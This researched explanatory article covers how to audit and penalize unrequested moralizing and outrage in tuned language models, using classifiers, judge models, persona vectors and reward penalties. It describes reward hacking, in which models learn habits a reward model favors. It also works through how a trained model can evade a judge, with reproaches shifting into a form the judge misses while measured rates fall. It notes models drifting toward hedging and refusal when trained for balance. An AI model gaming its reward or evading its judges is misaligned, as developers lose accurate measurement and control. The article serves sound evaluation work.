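Counting words from a list takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and shows exactly which words caused a change. People also broadly agree about which words belong on the lists. For *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, four trained research assistants rated words from the lists used in 2017. They rated the moral and moral-emotional words as more moral than the others, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

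That check concerned single words, and counting listed words can still be misleading about a whole text. The count includes "murder" in the plot summary of a detective novel, and "disgrace" when an assistant quotes a user's email. Counting listed words per hundred words of text corrects for length but not for these errors. Comparing answers to the same prompts before and after tuning helps more, because the topic words will mostly appear in both. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) describes the accuracy of word lists as very low but gives no figure.

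### Trained classifiers

The Digital Outrage Classifier, which Brady and colleagues built to study how likes reinforce expressions of outrage, labels tweets as expressing outrage or not. It was right on 75% of the labeled tweets that it hadn't trained on. About 44% of the labeled tweets expressed outrage, so always answering "no outrage" would have been right about 56% of the time. The classifier's F1 score was 0.71, which combines the share of flagged tweets that express outrage with the share of tweets expressing outrage that it flags.

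The team also compared the classifier with eight human experts, whose labels for the same tweets had a reliability of 0.88. Replacing one expert with the classifier gave 0.87. This test is fairly easy to pass, since replacing an expert's labels with random guesses would have lowered the reliability only to about 0.82. A general classifier of negative sentiment can't replace the outrage classifier, because the two agreed on only 29% of the tweets.

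The published figures imply that the classifier catches about 70% of outraged tweets and wrongly flags about 21% of the rest. Those error rates make the flagged share a poor measure of outrage when outrage is rare. If the same rates held for an assistant's answers and 2% of the answers expressed outrage, the classifier would flag 22% of them, and more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. If tuning doubled the true rate to 4%, the flagged share would rise only to 23%.

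If we know the error rates, we can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first model, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.21) / (0.70 − 0.21), or about 2%. If the false-alarm rate were really 20%, it would give 4%. Brady and colleagues therefore suggest trusting changes within a sample more than any single estimate. Subtracting one model's rate from another's removes most of the false alarms, provided the classifier makes the same errors on both. If tuning also makes answers more emphatic, false alarms may increase and be mistaken for a rise in outrage. The classifier learned from tweets about public controversies, and the team says researchers must validate it again on any new kind of text.

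Other classifiers detect moral content. Skórski and Landowska trained a small language model to do this in tweets and Reddit comments, then compared it with larger models that were only given instructions. The last row of the table is calculated from their published error rates.

| Detector of moral content | F1 on Twitter | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the same site | 0.93 | 0.81 |
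| Small model trained on the other site | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini with instructions | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Calling every text moral | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The scores look high partly because about 79% of the tweets had moral content, so calling every tweet moral did as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Errors also increased on unfamiliar text, with the small model's false-alarm rate on Twitter at 7.5% after training on tweets and 19% after training on Reddit. The instructed models missed more than half of the cases in narrower categories, such as appeals to loyalty or sanctity, and sometimes missed 90%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

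Even a perfect detector of moral content couldn't distinguish the flight lecture from the requested condemnation of the prison guards using the answers alone.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can give a judge model both the question and the answer, then ask it whether the user wanted a moral judgment. The judge can score each answer separately or compare two answers.

When a judge scores each answer separately, the results depend heavily on how strict the judge is. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two Gemma models check the same advice. One flagged accepted framings about ten times as often as the other, though both flagged them more often after training. Cohen's kappa for the two judges was only 0.08 on the starting model's answers. But the stricter judge flagged 97% of the answers that the lenient one flagged, so they differed mainly in their thresholds. Comparing two answers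 requires no such threshold, because the judge only has to pick the one that lectures more.

People also find comparisons easier. In Findeis and colleagues' hand check for *Feedback Forensics*, the two human labelers picked the same answer 88% of the time when both thought a trait applied. They agreed 82% of the time on whether it applied at all, but much of that agreement was chance, and the average kappa was 0.34 (0.09 for politeness). Anyone auditing a model for lecturing has to answer this harder question because they need to know how many answers contain a lecture, not just which of two is preachier.

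The choice of judge can also change the result. Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rescore the released models that Gemini 2.5 Flash had compared with GPT-4o. For each model, they subtracted Claude's score from Gemini's. They averaged these gaps over Google's models and subtracted the average gap for OpenAI's models, which belong to neither judge's family. This gives the change in the measured difference between Google's and OpenAI's models when the judge changes. They repeated the calculation with Anthropic's models in place of Google's.

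On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference between two families on a trait typically moved by about 0.1, and by up to 0.54. The largest change was for giving conclusions without full reasoning:

| Judge | Google's models | OpenAI's models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | 0.21 | −0.56 |

The two families look alike when scored by one judge but very different when scored by the other. Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from bias toward a judge's own family or from different interpretations of the trait. The ranking of the ten models changed less. The median rank correlation between the judges was 0.83, and sampling error limited the highest possible value to about 0.93.

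Changing the judge moved the differences in ethical considerations and in reinforcing the user's anger by 0.01 or less. This is weak evidence that judges are reliable on these traits, because most scores were already close to zero.

An audit with one judge could get even the direction of a change wrong, including when it compares two versions from the same model family. GPT-5.1 Chat used slightly less casual language than GPT-5 Chat according to the Gemini judge (0.03 compared with 0.12), but far more according to the Claude judge (0.63 compared with 0.09).

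### Asking readers

Provoking outrage is an effect on readers, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask them. But the wording of the question matters. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared how outraged Twitter users said they were with how outraged observers thought those users were, based on their tweets. Observers consistently overestimated the users' outrage, especially if they spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. According to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, the studies included 333 Twitter users and 650 observers, and observers didn't overestimate happiness in the same way.

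A question such as "How angry is this text?" partly measures what raters expect of political writing. Auditors should instead ask raters how angry the text made them, and at whom. They should report the answers separately for raters of each party, since a speech that infuriates one side and delights the other can have an unremarkable average anger score.

Some anger is justified. Most readers would be angry about the prison guards from the facts alone. To measure what the wording adds, researchers can show other readers a plain account of the same events and subtract their anger from that of the original text's readers. This method would miss the trick in the Harbour Party post, which works by placing two facts side by side. For that post, the comparison text should be a fuller account of the party's week, including its reason for closing the ward.

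### Directions inside a model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which measure a trait from a model's internal activity instead of its text. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find the pattern for a trait. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait, then to show its opposite, and a judge model discards the answers that fail to do so. They average the numbers at one layer over each set of answers and subtract:

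persona vector = average with the trait − average with its opposite

A new answer's score is how far its own numbers point in the vector's direction. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that such scores rose roughly linearly with the level of a trait requested in the model's instructions. But a judge model selects the answers that define the vector, so the judge's mistakes can affect the scores.

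One vector might work for both the starting model and the tuned one, which would be useful for an audit. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from very early in the initial training of OLMo 3, an open model, could still change the behavior of the fully tuned model. They tested vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, but not moralizing or outrage. A vector that can push a model toward a trait may also be poor at measuring that trait in ordinary answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to find a vector for some traits, though researchers can sometimes borrow one from a related model.

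Morality may be especially hard to isolate. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 open models on pairs of phrases that differed in one respect, such as whether someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The components that most affected the models' moral answers accounted for about as large a share of the effect on the other judgments (a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it). Internal features that had seemed specific to morality responded mostly to the word "morally".

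A vector built from lectures might therefore also respond to "you should book early". To check for this, researchers should test it on practical advice that nobody asked for and on moral verdicts that the user requested. It measures moralizing only if unrequested lectures score higher than both. Such a vector may exist, since the models in the study represented which kind of norm a phrase involved. When asked to identify the kind, they favored the human annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time.

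### An audit, step by step

An audit needs several kinds of prompts, because the same sentence can be a lecture in one context and a good answer in another.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The cheapest flight to Lisbon | Moral advice that nobody asked for |
| Moral | Whether prison guards did wrong | More judgment than the question needs, or a refusal to judge |
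| Political | What each party would do about rents | Hostility to one side, and anger among readers |
| Persuasion | A stump speech for a candidate | More attacks on opponents than before tuning |

Prompts should also cover several topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, such as medicine, and measured the same trait in others, such as cooking. The rates in two topics followed a simple rule:

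Φ⁻¹(rate in the new topic) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For sycophancy, the rates in the two topics were nearly equal. For unsafe advice, b was usually below 1, so the trait increased less in the new topic. If b were 0.5, for example, a rise from 5% to 20% in the trained topic would correspond to a rise from 2% to about 5% in the new one. An audit with prompts only about cooking could easily miss such a change. These models learned from examples of the trait, not from preferences, so the rule may not hold exactly for preference-tuned models.

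The audit itself could then run as follows.

1. Fix the prompts and the scoring rules before looking at any answers. Write each political prompt in matching versions for both parties, and describe each personal quarrel once from either side.
2. Generate answers from the starting model and from versions saved during tuning, with the same settings throughout. The starting model should already handle questions and answers, because a difference in prompt format can look like an effect of tuning, as it may have in Hu and colleagues' comparison. If the budget allows, tune the model twice to see how much the results vary between runs.
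3. Give the answers to two judges from different model families, preferably neither of them the family under test. Hide which version wrote which answer, and show every pair in both orders. Don't let the judges change during the audit. In the DeepMind study the model judged itself as it trained, and by the end the share of human-written argument pairs that it left undecided had risen from 34% to 47%.
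4. Have people rate a random sample from each version, including answers that neither judge flagged. This gives each judge's false-alarm and catch rates separately for the starting and tuned models.
5. Report the change both with and without a control for length. Users read the whole answer, so the uncontrolled figure describes their experience. The controlled figure shows whether the model lectures more in answers of the same length. Using identical prompts already controls for topic.
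6. Treat the direction of a change as established only if both judges and the human sample agree on it.

### What the reward favors and what drifts

If lectures have become more common, the developers will want to know whether the reward caused it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues investigated this by comparing answers to the same prompt. In outline, with length as an optional control, the regression is

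reward = baseline for the prompt + b × feature + c × length + error

The separate baseline for each prompt is essential. Suppose one answer to a moral question uses "should" four times and gets a reward of 2.2, while another uses it six times and gets 2.0. For a question about flights, an answer with no uses gets 1.2 and an answer with two gets 1.0. In an ordinary regression on all four answers, each additional "should" raises the predicted reward by 0.18. But within each prompt, each additional "should" goes with a reward 0.1 lower. The ordinary regression gets the sign wrong because the answers to the moral question have both higher rewards and more uses of the word.

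In the DeepMind study, answers that used "must" and "should" one standard deviation more than others to the same prompt received 0.12 standard deviations more reward. Bullet points became more common even though they were associated with slightly lower reward. Length is the clearest case of drift. Longer answers scored 0.30 standard deviations higher with the judge alone and 0.04 lower with the length penalty, yet answers still grew longer.

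A positive b doesn't prove that the feature itself raises the reward, since answers with a moral reproach may also be more thorough. Developers can check by deleting the reproach from an answer and scoring both versions. A straight line can miss the effect of a few extreme scores, so comparing the averages of exp(reward/β) from Shapira and colleagues' rule is also useful.

### How many answers an audit needs

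Suppose the starting model lectures unasked in 5% of its answers to neutral questions and the tuned model does so in 7%. The number of answers needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 0.05 and 0.07, this gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 answers per model. A rise from 5% to 10% would take only about 430.

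These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches 80% of lectures and wrongly flags 3% of other answers, the two rates will appear as 6.9% and 8.4%. The apparent rise is smaller than the real one, and detecting it takes about 4,700 answers per model.

Giving both models the same questions and pairing their answers can reduce the number of questions needed. Only the questions on which one model lectures and the other doesn't show a difference. Suppose the tuned model alone lectures on 4% of questions and the starting model alone on 2%. The rise is still two points, but about 1,170 questions are now enough. If the models lectured independently of each other, they would differ on about 11% of questions, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

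When researchers collect several answers per question, they should treat each question as one observation, because some questions invite lectures more than others and tuning may affect them differently. Asking 220 questions ten times each gives 220 observations, not 2,200. For each question, researchers should average the answers from each model, then subtract the starting model's rate from the tuned model's. Extra answers make the estimate for each question more precise, but they don't show how the model handles other questions, so adding questions is usually more useful than collecting more answers to the same ones.

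## How to penalize moralizing and outrage, and what a penalty costs

If an audit finds that tuning has made a model's responses preachier or angrier, its developers can change the ratings, the reward, the training process or the written rules. The table lists these options in that order, along with the traits researchers have tried them on.

| What developers change | Where researchers have tried it |
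|---|---|
| Reverse raters' choices in selected pairs | Refusals of harmful requests |
| Add pairs of answers that differ in one trait | Known biases of reward models |
| Subtract points for unwanted habits | Length, and stock phrases in counseling and fiction |
| Reward equal treatment of political sides | Slanted political rhetoric, including uneven moralizing |
| Hold the model closer to its starting point | Arguments about moral dilemmas |
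| Steer the model's internal activity | Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor |
| Put rules in the model's instructions | Slanted political rhetoric |

None of these experiments measured unwanted lectures on everyday questions, or anger in readers, so most of the evidence comes from neighboring traits.

### Changing the ratings

Movva and colleagues, for example, relabeled some of the Chatbot Arena votes. They ranked the pairs of responses by how strongly they contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the strongest cases. This raised the reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its scores on other skills, such as math and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

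If raters favored moral reproaches, developers could look for pairs in which raters preferred an unwanted lecture and reverse those too. They would have to read the prompts as well as the answers to avoid reversing pairs in which the user had asked for a moral judgment.

Relabeling also replaces the raters' judgment with the developer's. Few people will mind if the developer overrides a vote for help with a crime, but more will object if the vote was for a stern answer about eating meat. The effects can be large. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ranking of language models with the swapped votes, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of their comparisons.

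The public datasets contain so few outraged answers that developers would have little to relabel. They would have to write new pairs of answers that differ only in tone. For the tenant with the missing deposit, both answers could explain the deadline for returning it and how to file a claim, but only one would call the landlord disgraceful. The developer would mark the calm answer as better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took a similar approach, using pairs aimed at specific biases to reduce those biases in reward models.

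A thousand pairs like that would teach a reward model to always prefer the calmer answer. The set therefore also needs pairs in which the stronger answer is better, such as a plain condemnation of the prison guards paired with a half-hearted one.

New pairs may not solve the problem for long. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients as a counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They listed the bad habits the model picked up, then built about 15,000 pairs in which a reply without those habits beat a reply with at least one. A new reward model trained on these and the 30,000 original pairs was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). But when they trained the counselor against it, the quality of the replies again rose and then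 fell, and most of the bad habits that appeared were new.

### Subtracting points from the reward

Developers can instead leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from its score:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (moralizing score)

A judge model supplies the moralizing score, and λ sets how much it counts. Here is how λ can reverse a choice between two answers to the question about flights to Lisbon, with invented scores:

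| Answer | Reward | Moralizing score | Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares and a lecture | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Fares only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lecture wins when λ is below 0.25 and loses when it is above. An outrage score would work the same way.

Baldo and colleagues used a version of this formula with λ = 0.5. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent answers with their reward scores, looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one habit at a time to a list. A smaller judge model then checked every new answer against the list, and the answer lost half a point for each habit found.

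Without penalties, about 60% of the counselor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and in a second task almost every short story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties made such habits rarer but didn't eliminate them. Late in training, the penalized counselor scored 3.84 on an outside test of counseling quality, compared with 3.39 for the unpenalized one, and the penalized storyteller scored 60.8, compared with 56.0. The reward model scored the unpenalized model higher in both tasks.

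This is good evidence that penalties can suppress a habit that a reward model scores highly. But a lecture is harder to recognize than "Okay", because whether an answer is a lecture depends on what the user asked.

A penalty can also come too late. In this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt (16 in this case), and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all 16 contain a lecture, they all lose the same half point and the penalty has no effect. The penalty therefore works only if some answers still come without a lecture or the judge gives graded scores.

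The length penalty that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used didn't stop answers from growing longer. A computer can count words without error, so mismeasurement didn't cause the failure. Even when the measurement is perfect, a penalty can fail because it is too weak or compares the wrong things.

### Rewarding equal treatment

The closest test on moralizing comes from Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They wanted a model to treat matching political topics alike, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. They listed 38 ways an answer can favor one side while looking neutral.

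For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. It then placed the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and answers in the middle earned the most reward. On other prompts, the model was rewarded for being helpful and got less reward if it refused or hedged heavily.

Training Qwen3-14B on roughly 1,000 prompts raised its score for balanced rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness on political requests from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model tested scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 did the scoring, and it was not the judge used in training, so the improvement doesn't come only from fitting that judge's preferences.

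These scores combine moralizing with many other things, including selective facts and loaded words, so we can't tell how much the lecturing itself declined. The first measure rewards balance, so a model that scolded both parties equally would do well on it, though it should lose points on the second. The fairness of the scale's midpoint also depends on the two answers that define its ends. If Gemini wrote a mild left-leaning answer and an extreme right-leaning one, the midpoint would lean right.

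### Holding the model back or steering it

A higher β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, weakens every effect of preference tuning, good or bad. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the frequency of moral reproaches after tuning from 28% to 7%. Suppose that a clear answer in the first sentence, which raters value much more, adds 1 to the reward and appears in 20% of the starting model's answers. Tuning would make it nearly universal with β at 0.1, but would raise it to only 65% with β at 0.5.

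The DeepMind experiment on moral dilemmas penalized both length and departure from the starting model, and the model still learned to use "must" and "should" much more. The rise might have been larger without the second penalty, but the team didn't run that comparison. Penalizing any departure from the starting model makes sense when developers don't know what tuning will do. Once they know that the problem is lecturing, a penalty on lecturing interferes less with the other changes tuning makes.

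Developers can also subtract a persona vector from the model's internal activity as it writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't try this with moralizing or outrage. A "lecturing" vector may be hard to separate from practical advice, so subtracting it might also remove useful suggestions such as "book early".

### Written rules

Developers can tell a model not to lecture, and some have done so in their published guidelines. Instructions are quick and easy to change, but they have side effects. Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on political even-handedness. The models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount, so the average of the two scores hardly changed.

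Character training aims for a more lasting effect by teaching the model a described personality, such as tactful or slow to judge, until it behaves that way without being instructed to. The description still has to make clear what the model should do in hard cases. A tactful model would not bring up carbon emissions when someone wants a cheap flight, but it could also avoid saying that the guards were cruel.

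### Changing whose approval counts

The options so far don't specify whose approval the reward should measure. Suppose reply A to a political question pleases 90% of one side and 20% of the other, while reply B pleases 65% and 60%. If 70% of the raters belong to the first side, A has the higher average approval, 69% compared with 63.5%. If the score is the approval of the less pleased side, B wins by 60% to 20%. Scoring this way can penalize outrage without a definition or a detector, because a reply that attacks one side will usually lose that side's approval.

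In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected real ratings of this kind. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on divisive issues (20 in all) and had them rate AI replies without telling them which model had written each one. GPT-5.4 wrote some replies from one side's perspective and others with a short paragraph for each side. Scores run from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves).

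| GPT-5.4's reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Both perspectives | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No instruction | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The real gap between the sides is much smaller than in the invented example. With these averages, the balanced reply scores higher than the conservative one even if 70% of the raters are conservative (0.683 compared with 0.662). A one-sided reply scores higher only if at least about 78% of the raters share its side. So a developer with a reasonably mixed group of raters may get most of the benefit without changing how it combines their scores. A developer that learns from its own users, who may nearly all lean one way, has more reason to change how it combines them.

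On some issues, balanced replies lost more approval than the averages suggest. Conservatives' approval of the balanced reply on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of the one that took their side. People rarely disliked balanced replies, but those who did often complained of false even-handedness, as when one wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues measured approval but didn't train a model on it. Phan and colleagues name a 2022 method as the closest to their own. In that work, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write statements that people with different views could agree on. Phan and colleagues rewarded what an AI judge considered balanced, rather than the approval of people on each side. The obvious next experiment is to train one model on average approval and another on the approval of whichever side approves less,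 then compare how often each model attacks a rival group.

### What readers gain

A field experiment on X gives some idea of what people gain from seeing less hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered each participant's feed for a week.

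A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. Each had a control group with an unchanged feed.

In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. In surveys taken while scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. The differences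 in anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* notes that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

Reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The repost rate was 0.46% with the reduction and 0.74% without it, which may be a real drop, but the study was too small to establish one.

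The extension moved an average of 85 posts per person per day, but a penalty would have far less to remove from an assistant that seldom writes anything hostile. The penalty would probably help more where models write or rank political posts. The extension also left hostile posts on X for anyone who scrolled far enough, whereas a penalty in training stops the model from writing hostile text.

Piccardi and colleagues also targeted posts narrowly. A post could condemn a politician in strong moral language and keep its position if it showed fewer than four of the eight features. Developers could set a similarly high threshold for penalizing outrage.

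### Lectures the judge misses

Any penalty teaches a model to avoid whatever the judge detects, which may not be the same as lecturing. We can estimate the damage with the formulas from the start. For the model that gives a moral reproach in 5% of its answers, with a reward bonus of 0.2 for each and β at 0.1, the rate rises to 28% without a penalty. With λ = 0.5 and a perfect judge, it falls to 0.3%.

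Now suppose the judge catches 80% of reproaches but always misses the same kind, perhaps those phrased as friendly questions ("Have you thought about what this flight means for your grandchildren?"). These make up 1% of the original answers. They keep their bonus, so training makes them more common, and the overall rate of reproaches rises to 7.4%, higher than before tuning. Nearly all the remaining reproaches are friendly questions. If the developer audits the model with the same judge, the measured rate falls from 4% to 0.2%, so the penalty appears to have worked very well.

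Raising λ hardly helps, because the judge consistently misses certain kinds of reproach, and those receive no penalty. If it missed 20% of reproaches at random instead, every kind would risk a penalty, and the rate would fall to 0.7%. If the misses stayed consistent, adding a second judge that caught 80% of what the first one missed would lower the rate to 1.8%.

Baldo and colleagues observed part of this. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as fast with their method as without it until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered them. Updating the list during training partly addresses evasion, but only after a habit has become visible. For the final audit, developers need people or a judge that had no part in the training.

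### Blandness and silence about real wrongs

A model can avoid inflammatory statements most easily by saying very little. Phan and colleagues found that training one only for balanced rhetoric pushes it toward hedging and refusing.

They countered this by multiplying the score for balance by a score for helpfulness. For example, a polite refusal might score 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while a partly useful answer scores 0.4 and 0.5. Adding the scores favors the refusal by 1.0 to 0.9, but multiplying them favors the answer by 0.2 to 0. A penalty on moralizing could use the same design, so that an answer with no useful content scores zero however inoffensive it is.

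A worse failure would be a model that can no longer describe cruel acts as cruel. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training makes a flagged answer about 150 times less likely relative to an unflagged answer of equal quality. If the judge wrongly flags only the most forceful condemnations of the prison guards, those answers will almost disappear, and the user will get a milder judgment than the facts justify.

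Scoring by the less pleased side can have the same result. Suppose a clear condemnation pleases 95% of the public but only 20% of the guards' supporters, while a vague reply pleases half of each group. The vague reply wins, 50% to 20%. Stray and colleagues avoid this by applying their standard to disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to questions of fact, such as whether a documented beating happened, even if some people defend the beating.

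The best protection is to give the judge the user's question and have it apply no penalty when the user has asked for a moral judgment and the answer gives only that. Developers should also reward clear verdicts on a separate set of such questions, and check the model's answers to them after every round of training.

### Unequal effects

A neutrally worded penalty can still fall mostly on criticism of one group. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam, instead criticizing particular laws and movements. A judge model with a similar habit would flag harsh words about Islam but allow them about Christianity, and a model trained against that judge would learn to treat the two religions differently.

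If a judge mistakes a dialect for anger, the penalty will also teach a model to avoid that dialect, even when a user writes in it and wants help with a draft. Phan and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect while disavowing racial bias.

People make the same mistake. In Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?*, the psychologist Victoria Spring writes that observers see even mild anger from a Black man as extreme. Human raters could pass this bias on to a judge trained on their labels.

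Developers can test for such differences before training by swapping the parties in a complaint, or rewriting it in another dialect without changing its content, and comparing how often the judge flags each version. If it flags 20% of one side's complaints and 10% of the other's, they should fix the judge before using it as a penalty.

### The defense of outrage

The most basic objection to penalizing outrage is that outrage is sometimes useful. Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2018 that critics had overlooked how outrage motivates people to act together and make sacrifices to help others, according to the British Psychological Society's summary. Penn State reports that they cite a study in which women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. The women who got angry were more inclined to join collective action for equal pay, and more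 likely to take part in political action later.

Spring also warns that once people treat outrage as a fault in itself, the accuser's anger can seem worse than the offense. Someone accused of prejudice can then complain about the accuser's tone instead of answering the charge. A model trained with a blanket penalty on outrage could repeat this mistake across many conversations. For example, it might advise a worker to soften a harassment complaint that is accurate and ought to alarm its readers.

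Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, accept that outrage can do good but doubt that it does so on social media. They argue that anger makes people worse at weighing risks and long-term consequences, and that when outrage is easy to express, it is harder to tell which causes deserve it. Outrage can also silence the people it is supposed to help. They cite a survey in which 27% of American adults had held back from posting after witnessing harassment online, and 13% had left a platform.

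*Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach et al., 2025) supports these doubts about effectiveness. Among petitions that spread equally widely, those with more outrage tended to get fewer signatures. An assistant helping someone write a petition could fairly point this out and offer a version that stresses what signers can achieve.

That is advice, though, and the petitioner may still prefer the angry version. Spring and her colleagues defend people who express their own anger about a wrong they have seen or suffered. They give no reason for an assistant to add anger that the user didn't bring, for example by telling the tenant that her landlord is a disgrace after hearing only her side. A penalty can account for both points if it applies to outrage the model volunteers and exempts what users ask it to write, within the developer's limits on harassment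 and incitement. The campaign aide would still get a fiery speech, and a judge would check it for invented facts before checking it for angry words.
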